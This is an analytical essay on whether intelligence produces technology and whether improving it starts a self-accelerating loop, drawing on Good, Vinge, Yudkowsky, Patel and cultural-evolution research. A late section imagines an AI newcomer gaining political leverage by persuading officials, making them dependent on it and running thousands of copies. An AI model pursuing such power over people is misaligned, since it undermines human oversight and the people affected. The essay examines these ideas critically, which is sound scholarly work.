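# Intelligence as the source of technology, and whether improving it starts a self-accelerating loop

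## The argument and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a predicted event in which machines design better machines, those machines design better ones still, and human intelligence ends up far behind. The argument for expecting one is that intelligence produces technology and technology may come to improve intelligence, so whatever does the improving would keep getting better at it. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have disputed this reasoning since the 1960s. They now have some data, because AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own systems contribute to AI research.

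Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in a five-minute talk, the text of which dates from 2007. He began by pointing out that the chairs in the room, like most objects people see around them, are byproducts of human intelligence. He argued that humans came to dominate the Earth through intelligence rather than physical strength, and that everything from agriculture to nuclear weapons followed from a jump in intelligence tens of thousands of years ago. He then imagined engineers inventing a brain-computer interface, a direct link between brain and machine, that made its users substantially smarter. Those users would probably design the next generation of interfaces, and the users of that generation would do a better job designing the third. The purest case of this loop would be an AI that rewrites its own source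 code. His boldest claim was that improving intelligence "even a little" starts a process that accelerates, like a pen balanced on one end that falls the rest of the way once it tilts.

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence, broadly understood, is the source of technology.
2. More intelligence yields better technology, and yields it faster.
3. Technology can improve intelligence.
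4. The improved intelligence is better at making the next improvement.
5. Each round of improvement yields enough to make progress accelerate.

Premises 1 to 4 imply a loop, but acceleration also requires premise 5, which does not follow from the others. Suppose each improvement lets researchers find another one half as large. This is a loop, yet the total gain stays below twice the first improvement. The tipping pen illustrates premise 5 but is not evidence for it.

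In September 2007, on the blog of his institute, MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky distinguished a core claim from a strong claim. The core claim is that technology able to create minds smarter than the smartest humans would close the loop between intelligence and technology. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Even so, he called intelligence enhancement a "classic tipping point" under the core claim, although that claim strictly involves only a loop. In the post, technology has to improve on human intelligence "significantly" to start the process, while in the talk a little is enough. The talk is bolder, and someone who heard only those five minutes could easily think the strong claim follows from the core one.

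### Intelligence, feedback, acceleration

Yudkowsky used "intelligence" in the broad sense, to mean all the mental abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees and other animals. He included social ability, since social skills also reside in the brain. The narrow sense, book smarts, covers academic and abstract reasoning, roughly what schools and IQ tests reward. Premise 1 uses the broad sense, because farms and power stations took teaching, persuasion and organisation as well as abstract thought. A machine that gets better only at writing code has gained in a much narrower way, and premise 4 then needs a separate argument that such gains are the ones that help to build the next machine.

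Positive feedback means that the output of a process raises its own later output. A savings account is a mild case. Interest joins the balance and earns interest in turn, so the balance grows by more money every year, but always by the same percentage. Premise 5 uses "accelerate" in the stricter sense of self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for cases where AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. In the paper's models, this means that the percentage growth rate itself rises as the technology improves, with those inputs held fixed. A savings account doesn't qualify, and neither does a laboratory that moves faster only because it hires more people and buys more chips.

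### Good's "unquestionably"

The idea is half a century older than the talk. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. It includes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician Irving John Good, who described the explosion mechanism in 1959. Good's best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably"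 be an intelligence explosion.

Nearly all the strength of Good's argument comes from its definition. Anyone who accepts that a machine can surpass every human at every intellectual activity has already accepted that it can surpass them at designing machines, which is all or most of premise 4. Good asserts premise 5 in the passage without explaining why the second machine should arrive sooner than the first did, or why the third should improve on the second by as much as the second improved on the first. His explosion also begins with a machine that already surpasses all humans intellectually, a far higher starting point than the slight gain Yudkowsky's talk requires.

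Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him sometimes leave out that condition. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. That counts against his forecast much more than against his argument, which is about what happens once the machine exists.

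Good devoted about four of the paper's fifty-odd pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, the subject of the famous passage, and most of the rest to a theory of how groups of brain cells store and recall meaning. From that theory he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which has proved much more accurate than the date he predicted for it. Writers disagree about the year of the paper, probably because it took so long to appear. According to Good's note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he gave the underlying talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished amending the text in May 1964.

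Later authors tried to supply the argument that Good had skipped with the word "unquestionably". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham 2026). This partly supports the step from premise 4 to premise 5, but only if the design problems do not get harder as the designers improve. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, opens with Good's paragraph and focuses on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind one gets by using mental labour to build minds. The heading of its last section calls the subject "An Open Problem". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026), a survey of the vocabulary from Good onward, goes further and argues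 that Good's sentence is a mistake of inference. Even if machines take over all of AI research, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the rest.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, discussed Good's passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of the world stop working.

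Vinge's paper widened premise 3. Good had written about machines, whereas Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, intimate interfaces between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought amplifying human minds might well be easier than building AI from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems there. Yudkowsky's smarter interface designers are an example of amplified human minds.

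Vinge also offered a reason for speed, which Good's passage lacks. Natural selection tests a design by whether animals live or die. Humans can test it in their heads, as a "what if", and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. He argued that minds running such simulations much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals. This argument gives premise 2 some support, at least for problems that a mind can simulate. For the later rounds, Vinge mostly relied on seeing no obstacle, writing that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. This is milder than Good's "unquestionably", but it serves the same purpose in the argument.

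Unlike Good in his famous passage, Vinge described what failure would look like. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody had automated the design work needed to improve it further. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Premise 4 would have failed because no machine could do the design work.

In his MIRI post, Yudkowsky credited Vinge with a separate school, "Event Horizon", whose strongest claim is that nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do. He associated another school, "Accelerating Change", with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its strongest claim is that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Both claims differ from premise 5 and are hard to combine with it. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computer progress to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human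 designers will not change the curve. Yudkowsky found it very annoying that people mixed the three ideas together. His complaint was fair, since evidence for smooth technological growth over the past century is not evidence for a runaway.

### One term, several meanings

Recursive self-improvement, in its most basic sense, is AI improving the AI that makes the next improvement. Authors disagree about how strong the process must be, and how little humans must be involved, for the term to apply. Cunningham and colleagues could not establish who coined the term, but think it plausibly began with Yudkowsky, in work from 2001 that extended Good's argument.

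Two publications from 2026 use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently when writing about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, kept the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and said "we are not there yet". A reader could conclude from the first that recursive self-improvement had started and from the second that it had not, though the two may agree on all the facts. Clark himself uses the term both ways. Cunningham quotes him from the same month separating a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the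 productivity of AI laboratories.

Two of the economists behind the 2026 paper sorted other public uses of the term in a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help to improve models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The loosest sense is a technology that contributes to its own improvement, as good hammers help to make better hammers. According to the full paper, that would include almost every technology since the dawn of humanity.

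Engineers draw the line in yet another place. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 recent papers and finds "self-improvement" applied both to a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error and to an agent that rewrites its own code. It separates bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external standard, from the open-ended kind, where the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the surveyed papers belong to the bounded kind, so a paper with "self-improving" in its title may have little bearing on premise 5.

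Full autonomy and acceleration are also separate, although people often take one as proof of the other. A system could design its successor with no human help and still find each successor harder to design than the last. A company of human researchers could see its percentage rate of progress climb because its AI tools get better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that self-amplification begins when a system crosses a stability boundary, not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence. Cunningham and his coauthors decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

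The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. For Cunningham and colleagues, it means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In a reply to a critic, separate from the timeline, Muehlhauser (2012) required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. No physical process reaches infinity, so an objection that defeats the mathematical version may not apply to Muehlhauser's. This report uses Good's version, in which human intelligence is "left far behind" and which is much closer to Muehlhauser's.

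### Where the sceptics aim

People object to the argument for very different reasons. Some reject premise 1 because they think technology comes from skills and knowledge that people built up over many generations by learning from one another, so individual intelligence explains rather little of it. Others take "intelligence" to mean book smarts and reply that success in the world takes more than that.

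Critics of premise 2 grant that smarter minds have better ideas but point out that experiments, materials and factories limit how quickly those ideas can be put to use. The economist Charles Jones calls such bottlenecks "weak links" and argues, in a passage that Cunningham quotes, that economic growth accelerates only once the vast majority of them have been automated.

Vinge named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as opponents of premise 3. Both criticized the idea that a machine could have a mind. If their arguments are sound, they might rule out the route through computers, but smarter humans would still be possible.

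People who expect fast progress can also object to premise 4. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, raise an objection to their own view. Humans still choose which problems to work on, and if that judgment matters most, Claude is a capable assistant but could not drive AI progress on its own. They doubt this will remain true for long, but they do not claim to know.

Critics of premise 5 concede more of the argument than critics of the other premises do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes the singularity hypothesis as a supposition that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, followed by the claim that their intelligence will then grow at a rapidly accelerating rate. A critic of premise 5 can accept the supposition and still deny that growth will accelerate, arguing that each improvement takes more effort than the last or that some necessary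 input runs short.

Some of these objections weaken the argument more than others. If premise 5 is false, AI may still transform the world, but without a runaway. An objection to premise 1 weakens the argument less than it seems to. Even if agriculture and nuclear weapons were mostly products of culture, a machine that is good at designing machines would still satisfy premises 3 and 4, and we would still need to ask how strong the loop is.

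## Are social skills part of intelligence?

People who hear that intelligence is the source of technology often reply that success takes more than intelligence. Politicians, chief executives and pop stars often succeed without any talent for mathematics, while plenty of brilliant academics have neither money nor influence. If they are right, a machine could reason far better than any human and still not achieve much.

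Yudkowsky said near the start of his 2007 talk that "social skills reside in the brain, not the kidneys". In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on MIRI's website, he makes the same point about charisma and argues that people who hear the word "intelligence" picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, then judge the Singularity by that picture. He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, return to the question on a page titled *Isn't intelligence overrated?* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that nerds don't run the world, but they use "intelligence" to mean "the property that separates humans from mice", which includes the ability to move a crowd to tears with a speech as well as the ability to work out how to walk on the Moon.

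Much of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means, but one consequence of the reply holds under any definition. If charisma comes from processes in the brain, and machines can in principle do what brains do, then a machine could be charismatic, so it isn't safe to assume that advanced AI will be clever but bad with people.

The reply gives no reason to think that social skill improves along with other abilities, for example that a machine that gets better at programming also gets better at winning people over. Sight and speech both depend on the brain, yet a person can lose one and keep the other. The reply also doesn't imply that every mental trait is part of intelligence. Brains also produce stage fright, stubbornness and the appetite for power, which few people would call intelligence, although a political career may depend on them.

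Some of what makes people charismatic isn't in the brain. In the comments on his essay *Competent Elites*, Yudkowsky mentioned that the men at a gathering of executives were noticeably taller than average. A commenter put the correlation between height and intelligence at only 0.2 and concluded that height probably brings advantages of its own.

### Toddlers, apes and dogs

Yudkowsky's definition rests on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which psychologists have tested directly. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, several years before starting school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger, or pulling in a reward with a stick.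 Others were social, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, following a person's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do.

Herrmann and colleagues expected the children to outperform the apes mainly on the social tasks, because they think humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture and absorbing its knowledge. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on the physical tasks. The results fit the researchers' view well. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded in about 68% of trials, and the orangutans in about 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded in about 74%, the chimpanzees in 36% and the orangutans in 33%.

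Social skill accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees at this age, so anyone who defines intelligence by what separates the two species has good reason to include it. The same result counts against the idea that intelligence is a single power that improves every ability together, because these children combined human social skills with roughly ape-level physical reasoning. Similarly, according to earlier studies that Herrmann and colleagues cite, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. If a species can be better than another at one kind of task and not the other, the same could be true of machines.

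The experiment has weaknesses, several of which Herrmann and colleagues raised themselves. Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that a human partner made much difference. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes. For example, in 85% of trials the children inferred from a noise where a reward was hidden, compared with 61% for the chimpanzees. So humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

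The social average also depends heavily on one scale, social learning, which had only three trials. The children scored 86% on it and the chimpanzees 10%. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still a clear gap. Some researchers see learning from others as the origin of technology, so social learning is not a minor skill.

### Do the abilities rise together?

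Among humans, social skills are part of intelligence to a fair extent. Tests of emotional intelligence ask people to recognise, understand and manage emotions, and the better ones score the answers instead of asking people to rate themselves. *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) compared several statistical models of how this ability relates to other mental abilities. It proposed placing emotional intelligence on the second level of the standard hierarchy, below general intelligence and next to broad abilities such as visual processing and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) came to a similar view with 830 people and a different set of tests.

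In models of this kind, emotional intelligence correlates at around 0.6 with the other broad abilities, after correction for measurement error. This supports Yudkowsky's use of the word "intelligence". However, a correlation of 0.6 means that two abilities share only about a third of their variance, so many people will be strong in one and middling in the other. The components of emotional intelligence may also be only loosely related. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence?* reports that self-regulation skills operate independently of general ability. Emotion recognition and emotion regulation also predicted students' grades and engagement in opposite directions, once the analysis controlled for fluid ability and personality. All these tests measure whether someone knows the right way to respond to an angry colleague, not whether they can calm the colleague down.

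Yudkowsky's *Competent Elites* offers a more anecdotal case that the abilities go together. He found the chief executives and fund managers he met "visibly much smarter" than average, quicker to understand hard topics and readier to take up other people's suggestions. He had expected executives to have risen through charisma and flattery. He called the sample "incredibly cherry-picked", since he met them at events whose organisers thought of inviting him. Commenters added that companies select chief executives partly for seeming smart, so an impressive conversation is poor evidence of anything beyond the ability to seem smart.

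There is a more basic reason not to assume that human correlations hold for AI. In the 2007 talk, Yudkowsky said that all human beings fit into one small dot in the space of possible minds, and that AI is everything else. If he is right, the fact that verbal, visual and emotional abilities rise together in humans is very weak evidence about other minds, and researchers would have to test machines to find out whether they have social skills.

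*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on five standard emotional intelligence tests. The models averaged 81% correct, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies. One of the models then wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult for human participants as the originals. These results are strong evidence against the idea that machines can't handle emotional questions. But the tests provide a list of possible answers, so they don't show how well a model would do with an actual person.

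### What happens between brains

In the kidneys reply, social success comes from individual brains, but some of it may depend on how several people behave together. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, used a method from research on individuals to ask whether groups have a factor similar to general intelligence, or *g*. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others, and *g* is the single statistical factor that typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in their scores.

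In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups, and the researchers called it *c*, for collective intelligence. Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with how well it played, while its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, ended with an architectural design task. Individual intelligence predicted how well 63 people did on this task alone, but members' average intelligence did not predict how well the groups did.

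Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.26 with their average social sensitivity, which the researchers measured by asking people to read emotions from pictures of eyes. Among the groups that wore badges recording who spoke, those in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.41). Turn-taking is an interesting case for the kidneys reply because each person's brain decides when that person talks, but an even conversation is a property of the group.

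The contrast between social sensitivity and intelligence is weaker than its reputation suggests. With this many groups, each correlation could easily be off by 0.15 in either direction, so 0.26 and 0.15 are hard to tell apart. The eyes test may also distinguish poorly between ordinary people, since *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research suggesting that many of them score near the top.

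Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested the model in three studies with 312 people and found nearly the opposite result. Members' individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ, whereas a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2%. A gap this large probably reflects different tests and statistical models as well as different people.

Larger analyses have not settled the matter. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted that factor best, followed by the skill of its members. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on her earlier work. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate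 tasks (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). Only four of the studies, covering 366 groups, had taken account of the members' own intelligence, which is necessary to tell whether *c* adds anything to having clever members.

Woolley's evidence somewhat supports the view that success takes more than individual brainpower, but it doesn't show that individual brainpower hardly matters. A company that runs many copies of an AI may also face the question of how much their success as a group depends on the intelligence of each copy, and data on human conversations can't answer that.

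### Is the claim true by definition?

A very broad definition of intelligence can conflate it with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

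This is a serious problem for premise 1. If "intelligence" means whatever brings success, and inventing useful things is a kind of success, then intelligence is the source of technology by definition. The premise would be true whether technology came from genius, patient copying or luck. We also couldn't use it to predict anything, because even if a machine had better test scores than the last one, we would have to wait and see whether it invented anything before we could call it more intelligent.

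Patel's example of Stalin doesn't quite fit his own definition, which required success in many domains. Stalin never had to prove a theorem or design an aircraft. He could order other people to do both, but if a ruler's orders counted as his own ability, anyone who took over the office would become more intelligent overnight, which can't be what we want the word to mean.

One fix is to define intelligence narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts. Psychologists can measure that skill without looking at how successful someone is, so premise 1 becomes a real claim. But it also becomes much less plausible, because farms and power stations took so much teaching and organisation. Patel adds that the most powerful people don't stand out on this measure, and that physicists don't run the world.

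Yudkowsky and Soares instead identify intelligence by a difference between species. This isn't circular, since "whatever humans have and mice lack" leaves open what that thing does. But it covers far too much. Humans differ from chimpanzees in their hands, voices and long childhoods, and from mice in nearly everything. Even if we count only differences in the brain, the supplement's list includes a soldier's steady aim. Premise 1 then means little more than that creatures with human brains made all the technology. This is true, but it doesn't identify which of the brain's abilities were responsible, and an AI may have only some of them.

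A better method is to choose a wide range of tasks in advance, score people or machines on them, and then check whether the scores predict success at something else. Woolley and colleagues scored groups on one set of tasks and then had them play checkers. The groups' scores predicted how well they played, but their members' average intelligence did not, which shows that such a prediction can fail. For AI, researchers would score systems on general tests and then check whether the higher scorers actually speed up research.

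To compare two minds fairly, we also have to give them the same money, contacts and authority and see how far each one gets. Stalin's office would no longer count in his favour. He would probably still do quite well, which seems right for a cobbler's son who outmanoeuvred a whole party leadership. But a single career depends a lot on luck, so the definition should be based on how well a mind would do on average over many starts.

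With these two repairs, premise 1 can be false, as a premise about the world should be. They also separate the source of technology from the source of personal power, which Patel's definition had joined. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. He argues that Britain became powerful because it had lots of people like Trevithick, and cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with how well a country does. Some of the causation across countries could run the other way, since richer countries can pay for better schools and keep children healthier. But if Patel is even roughly right, intelligence can be a major source of technology while doing rather little for the person who has it, and a loop between intelligence and technology doesn't need intelligence to be a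 source of personal power as well.

### A newcomer with a politician's gifts

*The Power of Intelligence* contains two more replies like the kidneys joke. When people say intelligence is no match for a gun, Yudkowsky answers that guns didn't grow on trees. When they ask where an AI would get money, he answers that humans imagined money into existence. Both answers are correct about the human species, but the fact that human intelligence invented guns doesn't help a person facing one, and a person without money can't get it by imagining it.

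The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* separates the power you have in yourself from the power other people grant you. It calls much of the second kind "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because a bank has agreed to respond to his password and signature. He may have needed cleverness to arrange this, but he doesn't need it to use the account today. Patel makes a similar point about Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate.

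Imagine a newcomer with the social skill of a great politician. It reads people as well as the politician does, remembers what they care about and finds the right words. But it has no allies, no reputation and no body, and the law doesn't recognise it as a person. Suppose it wants a parliament to pass a bill.

On its first day, the newcomer has every power that works through conversation alone. It can work out what a wavering member of parliament is afraid of, write a speech that would move her voters, and perhaps persuade her if she answers the phone. But she returns the politician's calls because of who he is, and she has never heard of the newcomer. It can't vote for the bill, offer her a job in government or threaten to campaign against her. It can promise to help her later, but nobody has seen it keep a promise. It also lacks some of the politician's knowledge that people tend not to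 write down, such as who owes whom a favour.

The newcomer could acquire some of this. It could earn a reputation by keeping small promises, and gain allies by being useful to them. It could also earn money, though a person or company would have to hold the account. People could go to dinners and shake hands on its behalf. The quickest route would probably be to advise someone who already holds office, and so use powers that would take it years to build up. The official could dismiss it, at least until he came to depend on it. Legal standing and a vote would be harder to get, because it would have to persuade people to change the law, and institutions are often slow.

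If the newcomer is software, it could run as many copies and get to know thousands of officials at once, which no politician has ever been able to do. A commenter on Patel's essay describes thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI working together, each of which could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. But each official would still need time to see whether the system kept its word. And if the officials knew they were all dealing with the same system, one copy caught in a lie could ruin the reputation of all the others.

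We can only guess how far it would get. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* argues that power grows mainly in proportion to the power someone already has, which would make the early stages slow. The essay leaves open whether any individual in history has made the drastic leap people imagine for a superintelligence, but says a mind far enough ahead of everyone else probably could. Humans as a species made such a leap past the other animals, but that precedent is weaker than it looks because those animals had no banks, passwords or laws.

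The essay also suggests that both sides may be generalising from their own lives. World leaders know how much depends on having the right access, and may underrate what a very capable outsider could do. Many of the people who worry about AI are self-taught outsiders, and may overrate it.

An AI that works on AI research needs much less than the newcomer does. The company that runs it already has computers, money and legal standing, and can give the AI as much access to them as it likes. The AI could therefore be poor at politics and still help build its successor. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. In that case, the firm would give its AIs a position that would take them a long time to reach through social skill alone.

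## Is intelligence the source of technology?

Premise 1 can mean at least three things, because "source" is vague. On the necessity reading, technology needs intelligence but may also need other things. On the species reading, intelligence explains why humans have technology and chimpanzees don't. On the differences reading, differences in intelligence explain why some people, places and periods produce more technology than others.

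Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door didn't.

The claim that intelligence is necessary for technology is the hardest to deny, but it needs a qualification. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of organisms with very limited minds. A spider's web, for example, is a sophisticated trap that no spider had to think of. But natural selection took a very long time to produce the web, and humans invent tools much faster. So intelligence is necessary for technology that changes within a few generations, which is the only kind that matters to an argument about AI.

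### One species with spacecraft

Yudkowsky mostly argues for the species reading. In the MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence*, he retells prehistory as an arms race between animals with claws, shells and venom, which humans won without any of these. Human fingers are too weak to break a tree, and human bodies can't get hot enough to melt metal. Yet humans tamed fire, cultivated wheat, cured smallpox and built airplanes, which he credits to "one trick", intelligence.

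This is good evidence that something in the human brain made the difference, since muscles and teeth clearly didn't. But humans are also the only species with grammatical language, and they learn from each other far more than other animals do. With only one successful species to study, we can't tell which of its abilities was responsible. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) accepts that humans are too unusual for statistical tests across species to settle such questions.

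Pinker describes how intelligence might produce technology. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism's body, and those organisms evolve defences such as speed, armour and poison. Humans get around these defences by reasoning about cause and effect. They can imagine a trap, predict what the prey will do, build the trap and correct its faults within a lifetime, while the prey can evolve a response only over many generations. Pinker, following earlier authors, calls this way of life the cognitive niche. It also includes language and cooperation between unrelated people, and he thinks know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable.

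One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters had filled a burrow with smoke and dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened at the surface for the knot. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the ground to show them where to dig, and they found the armadillo on the first attempt. Pinker says that the hunters inherited some of their reasoning from earlier generations and improvised some of it. But we can't tell from the story whether the man thought of using the vine himself or learned it from an older relative.

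### A beach on King William Island

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think that Pinker gives individual reasoning too much credit. They agree that humans are probably smarter than chimpanzees, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. They attribute technology to cultural accumulation, in which people learn skills from others, improve them slightly and pass them on, until the tools are better than anything one person could invent in a lifetime.

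Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. There were no trees, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, so the bows had to be short, and short bows break easily when bent. Inuit bowyers solved this by making the limbs thin and wide, curving them backwards, and lashing a web of sinew along the side that stretches. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any reader could work all this out alone before freezing to death.

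Some explorers were in nearly that position. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 with two ships, food for three years and a large library, and the ice trapped him at King William Island. According to Boyd's Leakey Foundation post *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit families had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the local Inuit, the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

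The contrast shows that intelligence isn't enough, but it is a poor measure of how much culture matters. Franklin's tinned food may have given his men lead poisoning, and 129 people would have been a heavy burden on land where the inhabitants lived in small groups. The sailors also had only about two years to learn what the Inuit had developed over centuries. Still, Franklin's men, Amundsen's men and the Netsilik all had human brains, and there is no reason to think the Netsilik had better ones. If they didn't, people of similar intelligence can have very different technology, which is a problem for the differences reading but not for the species reading.

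The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a cleaner case. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of this isolated group, who knew how to make the most complicated tools, and by custom the survivors buried the tools with their owners. When explorers visited in the 1850s and 1860s, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, although char were plentiful in the streams. They remembered that these things existed but couldn't make them. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back, and the group adopted them at once. The Polar Inuit knew their environment, badly needed the tools and even knew roughly what they were trying to make, but they didn't reinvent them in forty years. However, a very small group also has very few potential inventors.

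### Good designs without good theories

Pinker's account includes learning from others. He notes that know-how is what economists call a nonrival good, which a person can share and still have. Someone who teaches you to fish still knows how to fish. Through language, a person can tell others in a few seconds about a discovery that took years of trial and error.

Boyd and colleagues reply, using mathematical models of evolution, that copying would leave a population no better off if all it did was save effort. When copiers are rare, they do better than people who learn for themselves, because they get the same knowledge with less effort, so copying spreads. But as copiers become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and what they pick up is more often out of date or suited to some other place. Copying stops spreading once this drawback cancels out the benefit of the effort saved,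 and the population is then on average exactly as well adapted as if nobody had ever copied. Culture therefore benefits a population only if it also helps people arrive at better ideas.

Technology can improve without anyone understanding why it works. One way is by keeping small improvements. About half of all small random changes to a decent bow will make it better, whereas most large changes will ruin it, so a boy who starts with his grandfather's improved bow needs only to tinker. Another way is by copying whoever is most successful. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours, you can copy its thickness, taper and sinew plait, and you'll get a better bow even if only the plait matters and neither of you knows it. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating several kinds of sea creature that often carry toxins, although the women offer quite different explanations for the taboos.

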